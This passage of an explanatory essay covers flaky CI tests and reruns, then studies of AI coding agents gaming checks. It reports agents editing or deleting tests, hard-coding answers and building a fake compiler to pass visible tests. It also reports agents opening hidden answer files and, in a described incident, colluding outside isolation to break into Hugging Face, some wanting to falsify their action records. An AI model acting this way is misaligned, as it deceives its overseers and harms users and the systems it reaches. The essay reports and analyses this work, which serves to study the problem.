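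Developers had restarted 1.72% of all builds, or roughly 5% of the unsuccessful ones. Of the restarted builds, 47% went from failing to passing. Where the original failure came from a test, 4,586 of 8,384 builds passed after the restart. Some of those 4,586 failures were false alarms and some may have been intermittent faults, but the change from failing to passing looks the same in both cases. After a restart, Travis CI showed only the new result.

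*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects. About 1.1% of builds were rerun for reasons other than needing a maintainer's approval to start, and 68% of these changed their outcome. The paper's headline figure of 3.2% is misleading because it includes the approval reruns, which make up two-thirds of all reruns. More than 10,000 builds needed at least two reruns before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20.

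Reruns are much more common in some projects, such as the open-source cloud-computing platform OpenStack, where developers can request another build with a "recheck" command. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) reports that developers used the command after a failing build in 55% of 66,932 code reviews, and that it changed the outcome only 42% of the time.

### When a flaky test finds a real fault

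Chromium automatically reruns a failed test up to five times. The build fails if every run fails. If any rerun passes, Chromium labels the test flaky and ignores it for that build.

Haben and colleagues collected the results of 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds over nine months in 2022. Every build contained at least one flaky test, and the average was 178. In at least one build, 2,343 tests failed all their runs, which they took as a sign of a real fault. Of these tests, 38.3% were flaky in other builds. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds, every test that found the fault was also flaky in other builds.

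This supports Chromium's reruns over ignoring unreliable tests altogether. Those tests could still block faulty changes because the reruns checked each failure, regardless of the test's past reliability.

However, we can't tell from the study how many faults the reruns hid. A real fault that appeared in 30% of runs would almost always have produced at least one pass in six, and so would have been counted as flakiness. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite mistake is also possible. A harmless test that fails half the time will, on average, fail six times in a row in one build out of 64. If a build contained ten such tests, they would produce a false "fault" about one time in seven, so the 38.3% may be too high.

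Haben and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a test's source code whether its failures were flaky. It wrongly called 76.2% of the failures from real faults flaky. Of all the failures it called flaky, 99.2% were flaky, but flaky failures outnumbered the others by more than 90 to one, so a program that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time.

### Masking without deceit

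In the earlier equation p = x + t, where x is real work and t is direct influence on the verdict, a rerun contributes only to t. It can make a failed build pass without changing the software. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or careless. The developer knows that most failed builds are false alarms, and the engineer who set the number of automatic reruns was trying to save colleagues' time. The reviewer sees a passing build and has no reason to ask how many failed before it. Together they discard failures until the build passes, and those failures can include one caused by a real fault.

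Frequent false alarms also change how people interpret a failure. A Red Hat work ticket, *Risk Analysis of CI Job Run Failures to Help Engineers Spot Signal*, says that developers miss or ignore failures because they don't trust jobs whose pass rates sometimes fall below 30%. Mozilla's *Understanding Treeherder Results*, a guide for Firefox developers, says that 3–10% of jobs typically fail, mostly for intermittent reasons, and that people sometimes mistake a real fault for an intermittent failure.

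Developers scrutinize false passes much less than false failures. Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam studied 142,387 jobs (the separate steps of a build) at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, in *On the Illusion of Success* (2025). Developers usually reran failed jobs within 15 minutes. They also reran 11% of successful jobs, but more than a third of those reruns came over a day later.

Aïdasso and colleagues think the reruns of successful jobs often reflect silent failures, in which a job reports success without doing all its work. They describe test jobs at TELUS that skipped faulty files because of how the system stored earlier results. The 11% is only a rough sign of how common silent failures are. Durieux and colleagues had also found developers restarting passing builds but couldn't discover why. When restarted, 93% of those builds passed again.

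In *Silent Success*, Jeon (2026) describes a system meant to block bad releases. It passed a release if no one had observed a violation. In one run, one part of the system carried out neither of its two checks, and another carried out only six of its eight. The checks that hadn't run reported no violations, so the release passed, and builds stayed green for two weeks. Jeon fixed this by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. Jeon then made the same kind of mistake while writing the paper, despite using tools built to prevent it.

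### Remedies and their costs

Recording every rerun is the least disruptive remedy. Mozilla opens a bug report for each intermittent failure and regularly adds failure counts to it. An example in Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures* lists 5 failures in 2,740 submissions over a week. If the failures jumped to 50, somebody could look for a new fault. But the faulty change may already be in the shared code by then, and the counts are useless if nobody reads them.

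Quarantine means continuing to run a flaky test without letting it fail the build. *Strategies for Handling Flaky Tests*, from the testing-services company RWX, recommends this over skipping the test, which it compares to deleting it. Quarantine keeps builds moving, but the test can no longer stop a bad change. If Chromium had quarantined every test that ever flaked, the 1,766 builds in which only such tests found the fault would have passed. An alert when a quarantined test starts failing every time would recover some of that protection.

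Repairing the cause is the only remedy that makes the check more accurate, and it takes the most skilled work. In one industrial case that Parry and colleagues cite, developers spent 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests. The clusters should reduce this work, since one repair can fix several tests. Ziftci and Cavalcanti built a tool at Google to find the lines of code responsible. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes an AI system at Uber that produced repairs for 47.6% of the flaky tests it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of those repairs. A poor repair can also do harm, for example by making a test wait longer when the program itself needs fixing.

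A team can also keep its reruns but use them only for diagnosis. Mozilla tells its developers to rerun every failure to find out which ones need investigation. How the team reads the results matters more than the number of reruns. With the fault that appears in 30% of runs, ten more runs will produce at least one further failure 97% of the time. A team that looks for a second failure will therefore nearly always find the fault, while a team that looks for a single pass will nearly always miss it. This diagnosis takes more computing and slows decisions. Requiring three passing runs of the whole suite would not work, because 95% of clean builds in the example with 1,000 tests would then fail.

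### The case for rerunning

One argument for reruns is that many failures have nothing to do with the change being tested. In Ge and Zhang's data, network problems caused 16% of flaky failures, and in all 15 cases that they examined by hand, rerunning the job was enough. On Travis CI, more than 78% of builds that had failed while installing other software passed after a restart. Investigating each of these failures would waste developers' time.

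Rerunning failed tests probably saves a lot of developer time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, while the cost of rerunning tests was negligible in comparison. According to Haben and colleagues, Apple reduced flakiness by 44% with less than 1% loss in fault detection. Apple did this by scoring and ranking its flaky tests, so the result shows that a company can safely remove a lot of noise, but not that rerunning tests until they pass is safe.

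Reruns can save time, but they also have drawbacks. In projects on Travis CI that used restarts, the median time to accept a proposed change was 48 hours if it included a restarted build and 16 hours if it did not. Some of that gap may exist because difficult changes fail more often and take longer to review. Reruns can also postpone necessary repairs. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) found that a quarter of job failures at TELUS were flaky, and warns that what looks like a temporary network problem may hide a deeper infrastructure fault.

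None of these studies measured what problems changes caused after release when their tests had been rerun until they passed. The nearest evidence comes from Firefox. *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* found a median of two crash reports for builds that passed all their tests. Among builds that failed at least one test, the median was 508 for beta builds and 291 for production builds. The number of people using each build may explain part of the difference. The study also concerns failures that developers ignored, which is not quite the same as rerunning tests until they pass.

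Rerunning failed tests seems reasonable for a team whose failures come mostly from network problems and overloaded machines. It is a bad choice for software in which rare timing faults do serious damage, such as a payment system that occasionally charges a customer twice.

### AI agents assigned to failing builds

An AI agent assigned to make a failing build pass can usually edit the program and the tests, whereas a restart button only lets a developer run the tests again.

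Repairing failed builds is hard, at least for cheaper models. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) gave four models real build failures and reran the project's full set of checks on each repair. The models fixed between 7.9% and 18.9% of the failures on the first attempt. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, produced 455 repairs that could be applied, and 107 of them passed.

Google has used an agent for this problem at a much larger scale. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which reads the logs of a failing test, edits the code and reruns the tests, for up to 30 minutes. Its instructions list updating the values a test expects as a possible repair. This is right when the developer meant to change the program's behaviour. But if the developer had accidentally broken the rounding in some invoicing software, the same edit would make the test expect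 the wrong amount.

Three experienced developers judged FlowAgent's repairs for 195 randomly chosen failures and found 131 correct and 64 incorrect or not quite right. The system is supposed to show a repair only after the tests have passed. If all 195 repairs met that condition, about a third passed the tests despite being incorrect or not quite right, with no sign that the agent was trying to cheat. Google lets developers decide whether to apply the repairs, and they did so on 28,554 of the 295,508 changes where FlowAgent posted them.

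Other agents have gone further than updating a value. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of several agents working together on user-interface tests, records agents that weakened a test's checks or deleted the test. It concludes that they were pursuing an observable pass instead of correct behaviour, which they couldn't observe. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of 1,350 Claude Code runs, used a checking tool that warns the agent when a file from the original change has disappeared. The tool's designers added the warning because agents are known to satisfy checks by deleting the code under test.

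Agents can also edit the instructions that tell the server what to build and test. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that, for four of five coding agents, builds succeeded slightly more often when the agent had changed these files. Claude Code's rate was 78.4% with such changes and 72.4% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The success rates don't show whether the agents repaired broken instructions or removed demanding checks.

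## Does feedback from the check lead AI systems to game it without further training?

Feedback can lead an AI system to game its check even without further training, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. Each result goes into the model's context, the text it reads before it acts again, so a failed attempt can change what it tries next. More rounds of feedback don't always increase the harm. In some experiments the harm grew over many rounds, in others nearly all of it came in the first round, and some models never gamed the check.

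The natural comparison is with blind retrying, which also produces more false passes as the number of attempts grows. Feedback adds to gaming only if it raises the chance of gaming on each attempt or helps the system find ways to pass that repetition alone would have missed.

### Tweets and essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes another early study, also from 2024, by Alexander Pan (a different first author) and colleagues. In that study, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The study used simulated people, and the toxicity was a side effect, since the model had not been asked to keep the tweets polite.

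Pan, He and colleagues tested whether the score could diverge from quality. They took 23 college application essays and had one copy of a model act as author and another as judge. The judge marked each draft from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and explained its marks. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human readers then marked every version on the same rubric, with three readers per essay, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

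When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the judge's marks rose well above the readers' marks. In the last round, the readers' marks fell while the judge's held steady. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both kept rising. GPT-4 also gave its own essays marks that were too high, but by the later rounds the readers' marks were rising too.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that they drift towards them together. One of their own results counts against this. A fresh copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation gave the GPT-3.5 essays marks close to the human readers' marks. If the essays had exploited a blind spot in the model, the fresh copy should have overrated them too. Perhaps the judge's standards slipped during the conversation, so that the sensor changed more than the essays did.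 But slippage alone doesn't explain why the gap between judge and readers was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the conversation. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

### Tests that contradict the task

Essay quality is a matter of opinion, so gaming is hard to count. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using programming tasks that agents could not pass honestly. It altered the tests for existing tasks to contradict the written specification. In some tasks it changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In others it kept the original test and added a second one that required a different answer. The instructions told each agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass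 meant that the agent had broken its instructions.

On 349 real bug reports, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The models cheated much less on short contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's newer ones already cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current agents cheat.

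Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose wording to 1% under the strictest, which included an instruction to stop if it found a flawed test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest wording. The loosest wording asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, so a model that passed them was still following part of its instructions. The effect was smaller on the bug reports, where looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

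Letting agents give up reduced gaming more than a prohibition did for some models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's gaming rate on the bug reports with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These results give some support for letting a pipeline return an "impossible" verdict, as Claude Code's /goal does, though the benefit evidently varies by model.

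When the tests were hidden, almost no agent passed an impossible task, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored performance on the ordinary tasks. This was particularly effective at limiting cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but other models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

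### Does the rate rise with the number of rounds?

Zhong and colleagues compared giving models one submission with giving them up to ten, with feedback after each failure. On average across the models, the extra submissions raised cheating on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. They also raised honest success on the ordinary bug reports from 80% to 83%.

That is a small increase. If every submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have brought the rate to 98%. So it looks as though agents that cheat on a task usually do so on their first submission, rather than starting after several failures. The comparison probably understates the effect of feedback, however, because an agent with a single submission still had up to 50 turns and access to the tests, so it could presumably run them and see the failures before submitting.

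*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a method for training models to write code over several rounds, includes a cleaner experiment. The researchers gave models 184 contest problems with four visible tests each. For each problem, they swapped the expected answers of two tests, so both were wrong. After each attempt, they showed the model one test its program had failed, with the program's answer and the expected one. The model couldn't edit the tests. The researchers then scored every program on a separate set of correct tests that the model never saw.

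| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 55.3% | 55.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.2% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

The figures are the share of programs that were actually correct after each round of feedback. Claude lost about 8 percentage points in the first round and another 9 over the next seven rounds. With correct tests it kept improving from round to round, so repeated editing did not cause the decline. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, declined once and then held steady, much as a room settles at a new temperature when a lamp warms the thermometer. GPT-5 swung back and forth, changing its program to satisfy a wrong test and then often undoing the change when a correct test failed.

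Whether feedback leads to this kind of gaming therefore depends on the model, even when the feedback is identical. The experiment was also harsh, because half of the visible tests were wrong. Once a model had written a correct program, it could only see a wrong test, because its program passed the others. A project with one bad test in forty would put much less pressure on the model.

An agent can also carry what it has learned from one task to the next. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in one continuous context. The researchers hid a file with the answer in a small file system available to the models, and counted opening that file as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always opened it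 again.

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", which seems too strong. After the first hack, the agent knows that the file exists and where to look, so repeating the hack takes no search. The late start is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even a constant small chance of finding the file in each game could produce many late discoveries. The experiment does show that memory can lead an agent to keep using a hack it found by chance, even though the model's weights stay the same.

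Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file in these ten-game runs. But Kimi read its opponent's secret instructions in 31% of runs in a set of two-player games, so not opening the file doesn't make a model safe in general. Similarly, GPT-5.4, its smaller version and Gemma 4 never opened a hidden answer in any game in a wider comparison of twelve models, but each exploited planted bugs in at least 28% of runs.

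Failure may matter more than the number of rounds. In single games, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the game got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses in Wordle. This fits the earlier model, in which gaming becomes easier than honest work once the honest work gets hard enough. The ImpossibleBench results need not contradict this, even though agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks. The altered tasks had no honest solution at any difficulty, so a more complicated codebase could only make cheating harder.

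### Long searches

Some pipelines add a second loop around the agent, in which an outer program runs the agent many times, scores each version of the software and chooses which version to develop further. A single trick that raises the score can then remain in every later version.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested such loops on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as a real user would. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test could require all three in one query. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

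Nearly every agent ended up with an almost perfect visible score, and more search did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the gap started fairly small and grew in the later steps. When the strategy was to always keep the best version so far, the typical gap stayed roughly level. The worst cases often got worse as the search went on.

However, the gap can widen even while the software improves. Suppose an early version passes 20% of the visible tests and 15% of the hidden ones, and a later version passes 100% and 60%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 40, but the later version passes four times as many hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues track the gap over time without showing the hidden score separately, so their curves show that the visible score became more misleading but not whether the software got worse.

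In one run, the feedback did lead Codex to game the check. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Codex had written a real one, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer loop selected the fake because its visible score was higher.

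An earlier study by the same team, reprinted as an appendix, has the clearest figures on the effect of search length. Three models from late 2025 spent 100 steps trying to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of each program by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

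With these models and this check, visible gains grew much faster than real ones as the search got longer. Zhao and colleagues count every visible gain without a real gain as reward hacking, which is too broad. Some agents may have used tricks such as switching off calculations that training needs. But an agent can also make a program faster without cheating and still not speed up the whole system, because the bottleneck is elsewhere.

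The team also had the model review its own search for signs of exploitation. Reviewing after 15% of steps cut the hacking rate on the graphics programs from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% of steps had no useful effect. On a set of optimisation puzzles, reviewing after every improvement in the score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. These results are too erratic to justify relying on self-review.

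Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so searching through more answers and picking the top one does no harm. Problems arise when the search can reach answers that the check overrates more than others, and these may be very close to the starting point. In an example from Wahi's earlier work, one change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. This is a single case, but such a prompt stays in use, so the false gain carries over to every later task without any change to the model's weights.

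### Mistakes and evasions

All these results mix honest mistakes with evasion. Code that has no use except to get past a test is a reasonable sign of evasion, especially when the instructions forbid such code.

By that standard, most of what Chen and colleagues observed was honest adaptation to a bad signal. They used GPT-5 to sort the changes that models made to satisfy wrong tests, and its labels matched their own in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, in 40–70% of the changes, the model took the test's wrong answer as a sign that it had misread the task, and solved a different problem that fit the answer. Models inserted the expected answer outright relatively rarely, and they could be open about it when they did. In one example, a model writing a program to recognise prime numbers received feedback that 0 should count as prime. It added a special case for 0, with a comment explaining that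 the feedback required it.

A loop can also produce a false pass simply because the check doesn't cover a requirement. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but failed to reject many invalid programs. The suite contained only valid programs, so no feedback had revealed the problem.

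ImpossibleBench has stronger evidence of evasion, including two solutions that are hard to see as attempts to write good software. In one task, a test required the same value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 created a value that counts as equal to any string. Another test required two different answers to the same question, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second.

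But a model can break the instructions without producing a false pass. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that was wrong about how Python works, corrected the test, and explained why. ImpossibleBench counts this as cheating because the instructions forbade any change to the tests, yet the software may have been fine. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on contradictory tests mainly by editing them (more than 79% of the time), so their cheating rates probably overstate how often they would deliver bad software. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including more that leave a trick in the program itself.

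The two kinds of gaming also seem to change differently as models get stronger. On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, and deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but broke in combination, and stronger models are better at avoiding those. On ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, since getting past a contradictory test takes some skill. A stronger model may therefore make fewer honest mistakes under feedback but be better able to evade a check that honest work can't satisfy.

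How a model responds to feedback also depends on its earlier training. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write code using correct tests, they counted 855 cases in which it changed a program to fit a wrong test, up from 229 before.

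## How far does training, rather than the loop, explain check-gaming by AI agents?

Training explains much of the check-gaming by AI agents. Two versions of one model, trained with different rewards, can game the same tests at very different rates. But the conditions of a run also matter, since new instructions and tools can make some kinds of misbehaviour a hundred times rarer without retraining. The two causes are hard to separate because much of a model's training takes place inside loops that end in a check.

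### How training selects for gaming

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated check scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in passing attempts more likely. An attempt that passes by gaming the check earns the same reward as one that passes by completing the task.

A simplified version shows how this can add up. Suppose that after each round, the developers keep only the passing attempts and train the model to imitate them. Let g be the share of attempts that game the check, q the chance that a gaming attempt passes, and h the chance that an honest attempt passes. Then

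new odds of gaming = (q/h) × old odds, where the odds are g/(1 − g)

If 1% of attempts initially game the check, q is 0.9 and h is 0.6, the odds of gaming rise by half each round. Gaming reaches 37% of attempts after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If gaming passes less often than honest work, the same rule gradually removes it. Real training methods are more complicated, and habits learned on one task carry over to others, so the example is more useful for predicting the direction of change than its speed.

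On a task that nobody can do honestly, h is zero, so every passing attempt games the check and the model learns only from those attempts. However, training can't strengthen gaming until some attempt has found a way to do it.

The same process strengthens honest mistakes that happen to pass. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic checks with human labels on 450 runs by AI assistants in a simulated smartphone. Of the runs that an AI judge passed, only 53% were correct. The figure was 99% for a stricter check, which compared every change the assistant made with a list of correct changes. A model trained on verdicts like the judge's would learn from false passes nearly as often as from true ones. The stricter check might also become less reliable if a model trained on it and learned which errors it misses.

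### One model, two rewards

In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team tested the effect of the reward directly by training two versions of Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs in real software. One version was rewarded only for passing the tests. For the other, a monitor also examined the record of each attempt, including the commands, the files opened and the websites visited, and reduced the reward if the model had, for example, looked up the developers' own fix. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer searched for new tricks and added them to the list that the monitor checked for.

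The team then tried both versions on three sets of bug reports. These are the averages:

| Share of attempts that | Trained on tests alone | Trained on tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| passed the tests without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. Someone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model that cheated more.

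Both versions faced the same bug reports and tests, so the difference probably comes from their training. The training records support this, since without the monitor, the share of attempts that passed the tests could stay high while the share that passed cleanly dropped sharply late in the run.

The same monitor shaped the training and produced the counts, so the 1.3% leaves out any trick it couldn't recognise. Many of the behaviours it counted amount to finding a fix that somebody else had written. That is often sensible when a user just wants the bug gone, but it defeats the purpose of a task meant to teach or measure debugging. The 37.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would deliver broken software.

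Training doesn't favour every kind of gaming. The Qwen team reviewed the model's attempts on its training tasks after closing several known leaks. About 60% of all attempts passed. Among attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution, 72% passed, but the figure was only 47% for attempts that tampered with the tests and 41% for those that tampered with the program that runs them. By the rule above, training should encourage the retrieval and discourage the tampering, which occurred in 3.7% and 8.3% of attempts. (Agents may tamper mainly when a task is hard, though, and comparing attempts at the same task could give a different answer.)

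The flaw in the check also affects which habit the model learns. When an AI judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Code length stayed stable when the judge instead based its scores on how the pages behaved during use in a browser.

The Qwen team call reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". Their own experiment is more encouraging, because they held detected gaming near 1% by repeatedly updating their check. They also make a weaker claim that is easier to accept, doubting that any fixed check would keep working as models improve.

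### When cheating spoils the measurement

In June, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much (METR, 2026). METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

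METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
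| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This suggests that the model matters as well as the loop, though a more capable model may also be better at finding ways to cheat. METR published no rate, and it believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

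In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by fabricating results. This count does not give a rate, which would also require the number of runs without such incidents.

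If later models cheat less in such tests, training may have made them more honest, or it may have taught them to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a model that showed far less misbehaviour. It also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, since penalising bad intentions there could teach a model to conceal them.

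### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those that joined were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

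METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, although early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers. Most of them had already calculated the right flag. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag by exploiting the intended flaw.

METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers could assign an agent several motives, and they labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR had no time to check these labels in detail, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

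The agents got some private data from Hugging Face but nothing that helped them with the scorer. The extra check they anticipated did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, which checked only the flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The loop in the previous section works by returning a failing verdict to the model. Here the scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the run, so no agent saw a verdict while it was working. The agents acted on the verdict they expected from a check they had partly imagined. Their concern with passing must therefore have come from their instructions, their training or both. The instructions did warn that any other method would fail, which gave the agents a reason to worry about their method. But an agent that simply followed the instructions would have reported that it couldn't complete the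 task.

A detail in METR's report hints that training plays a part. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in falsifying their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, training taught them which evidence a check uses. METR also acknowledges that the agents might have picked up the idea from the paper.

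### What OpenAI found in its training records

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI looked into this itself, using AI to review records from past training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which strengthened the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website with a specified update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched the system for another way, took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

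The website task shows how the loop and training can combine. The agent couldn't finish the job as intended, so it kept looking until it found another way, and the reward then made such searches more likely on later tasks. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't ensure that every task can be solved as intended. The Qwen team also found faulty tasks in its collection, some with tests that required a spelling mistake. Tasks that its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty.

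OpenAI published graphs of misbehaviour rising during one training run, but they don't prove that the rewards caused the increase. The model was presumably becoming more capable at the same time, and might have found more ways to cheat for that reason alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that reinforcement "may have contributed".

OpenAI also found evidence that the conditions of the run mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any of its models. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussions. Time explains part of this, because an agent stops once it solves its task but can keep exploring while it is stuck.

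(The test's authors think that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. If they are right, at least 70 of the 700 tasks that OpenAI counts as solved had only false passes.)

Instructions and tools had the largest measured effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and agent software from its commercial products could cut the rate by more than 99% compared with the sparse instructions used for research. Since OpenAI changed both together, the result doesn't show which helped. The model behind most of the attack may not have been part of these experiments, because OpenAI had shut it down by 25 July.

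Even under the original conditions, a few agents read about the attack and declined to take part, one reasoning that it was "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the agents already in the discussions quickly joined in, so the refusals are weak evidence that training had given the model a firm limit.

### Separating training from the loop

Gaming fell by a factor of nearly 30 in the Qwen experiment, which changed the training but not the tests. In OpenAI's experiment, break-ins fell by a factor of 100 or more when the run's conditions changed and the model's training stayed the same. Both effects are large, but they concern different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, so we can't tell from these numbers whether training or the run's conditions matter more.

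To find out, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment. They could take a model from before its reinforcement learning and the same model from afterwards, and give each either a single attempt or a long run with feedback. The table gives invented gaming rates for three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Before training, one attempt | Before training, long run | After training, one attempt | After training, long run |
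|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 2% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Loop alone | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Only the combination | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% |

The last column is the same in every row, and it also describes nearly every reported incident, since the agents people use in long runs have already been through this training. More incidents of the same kind would therefore not settle the question.

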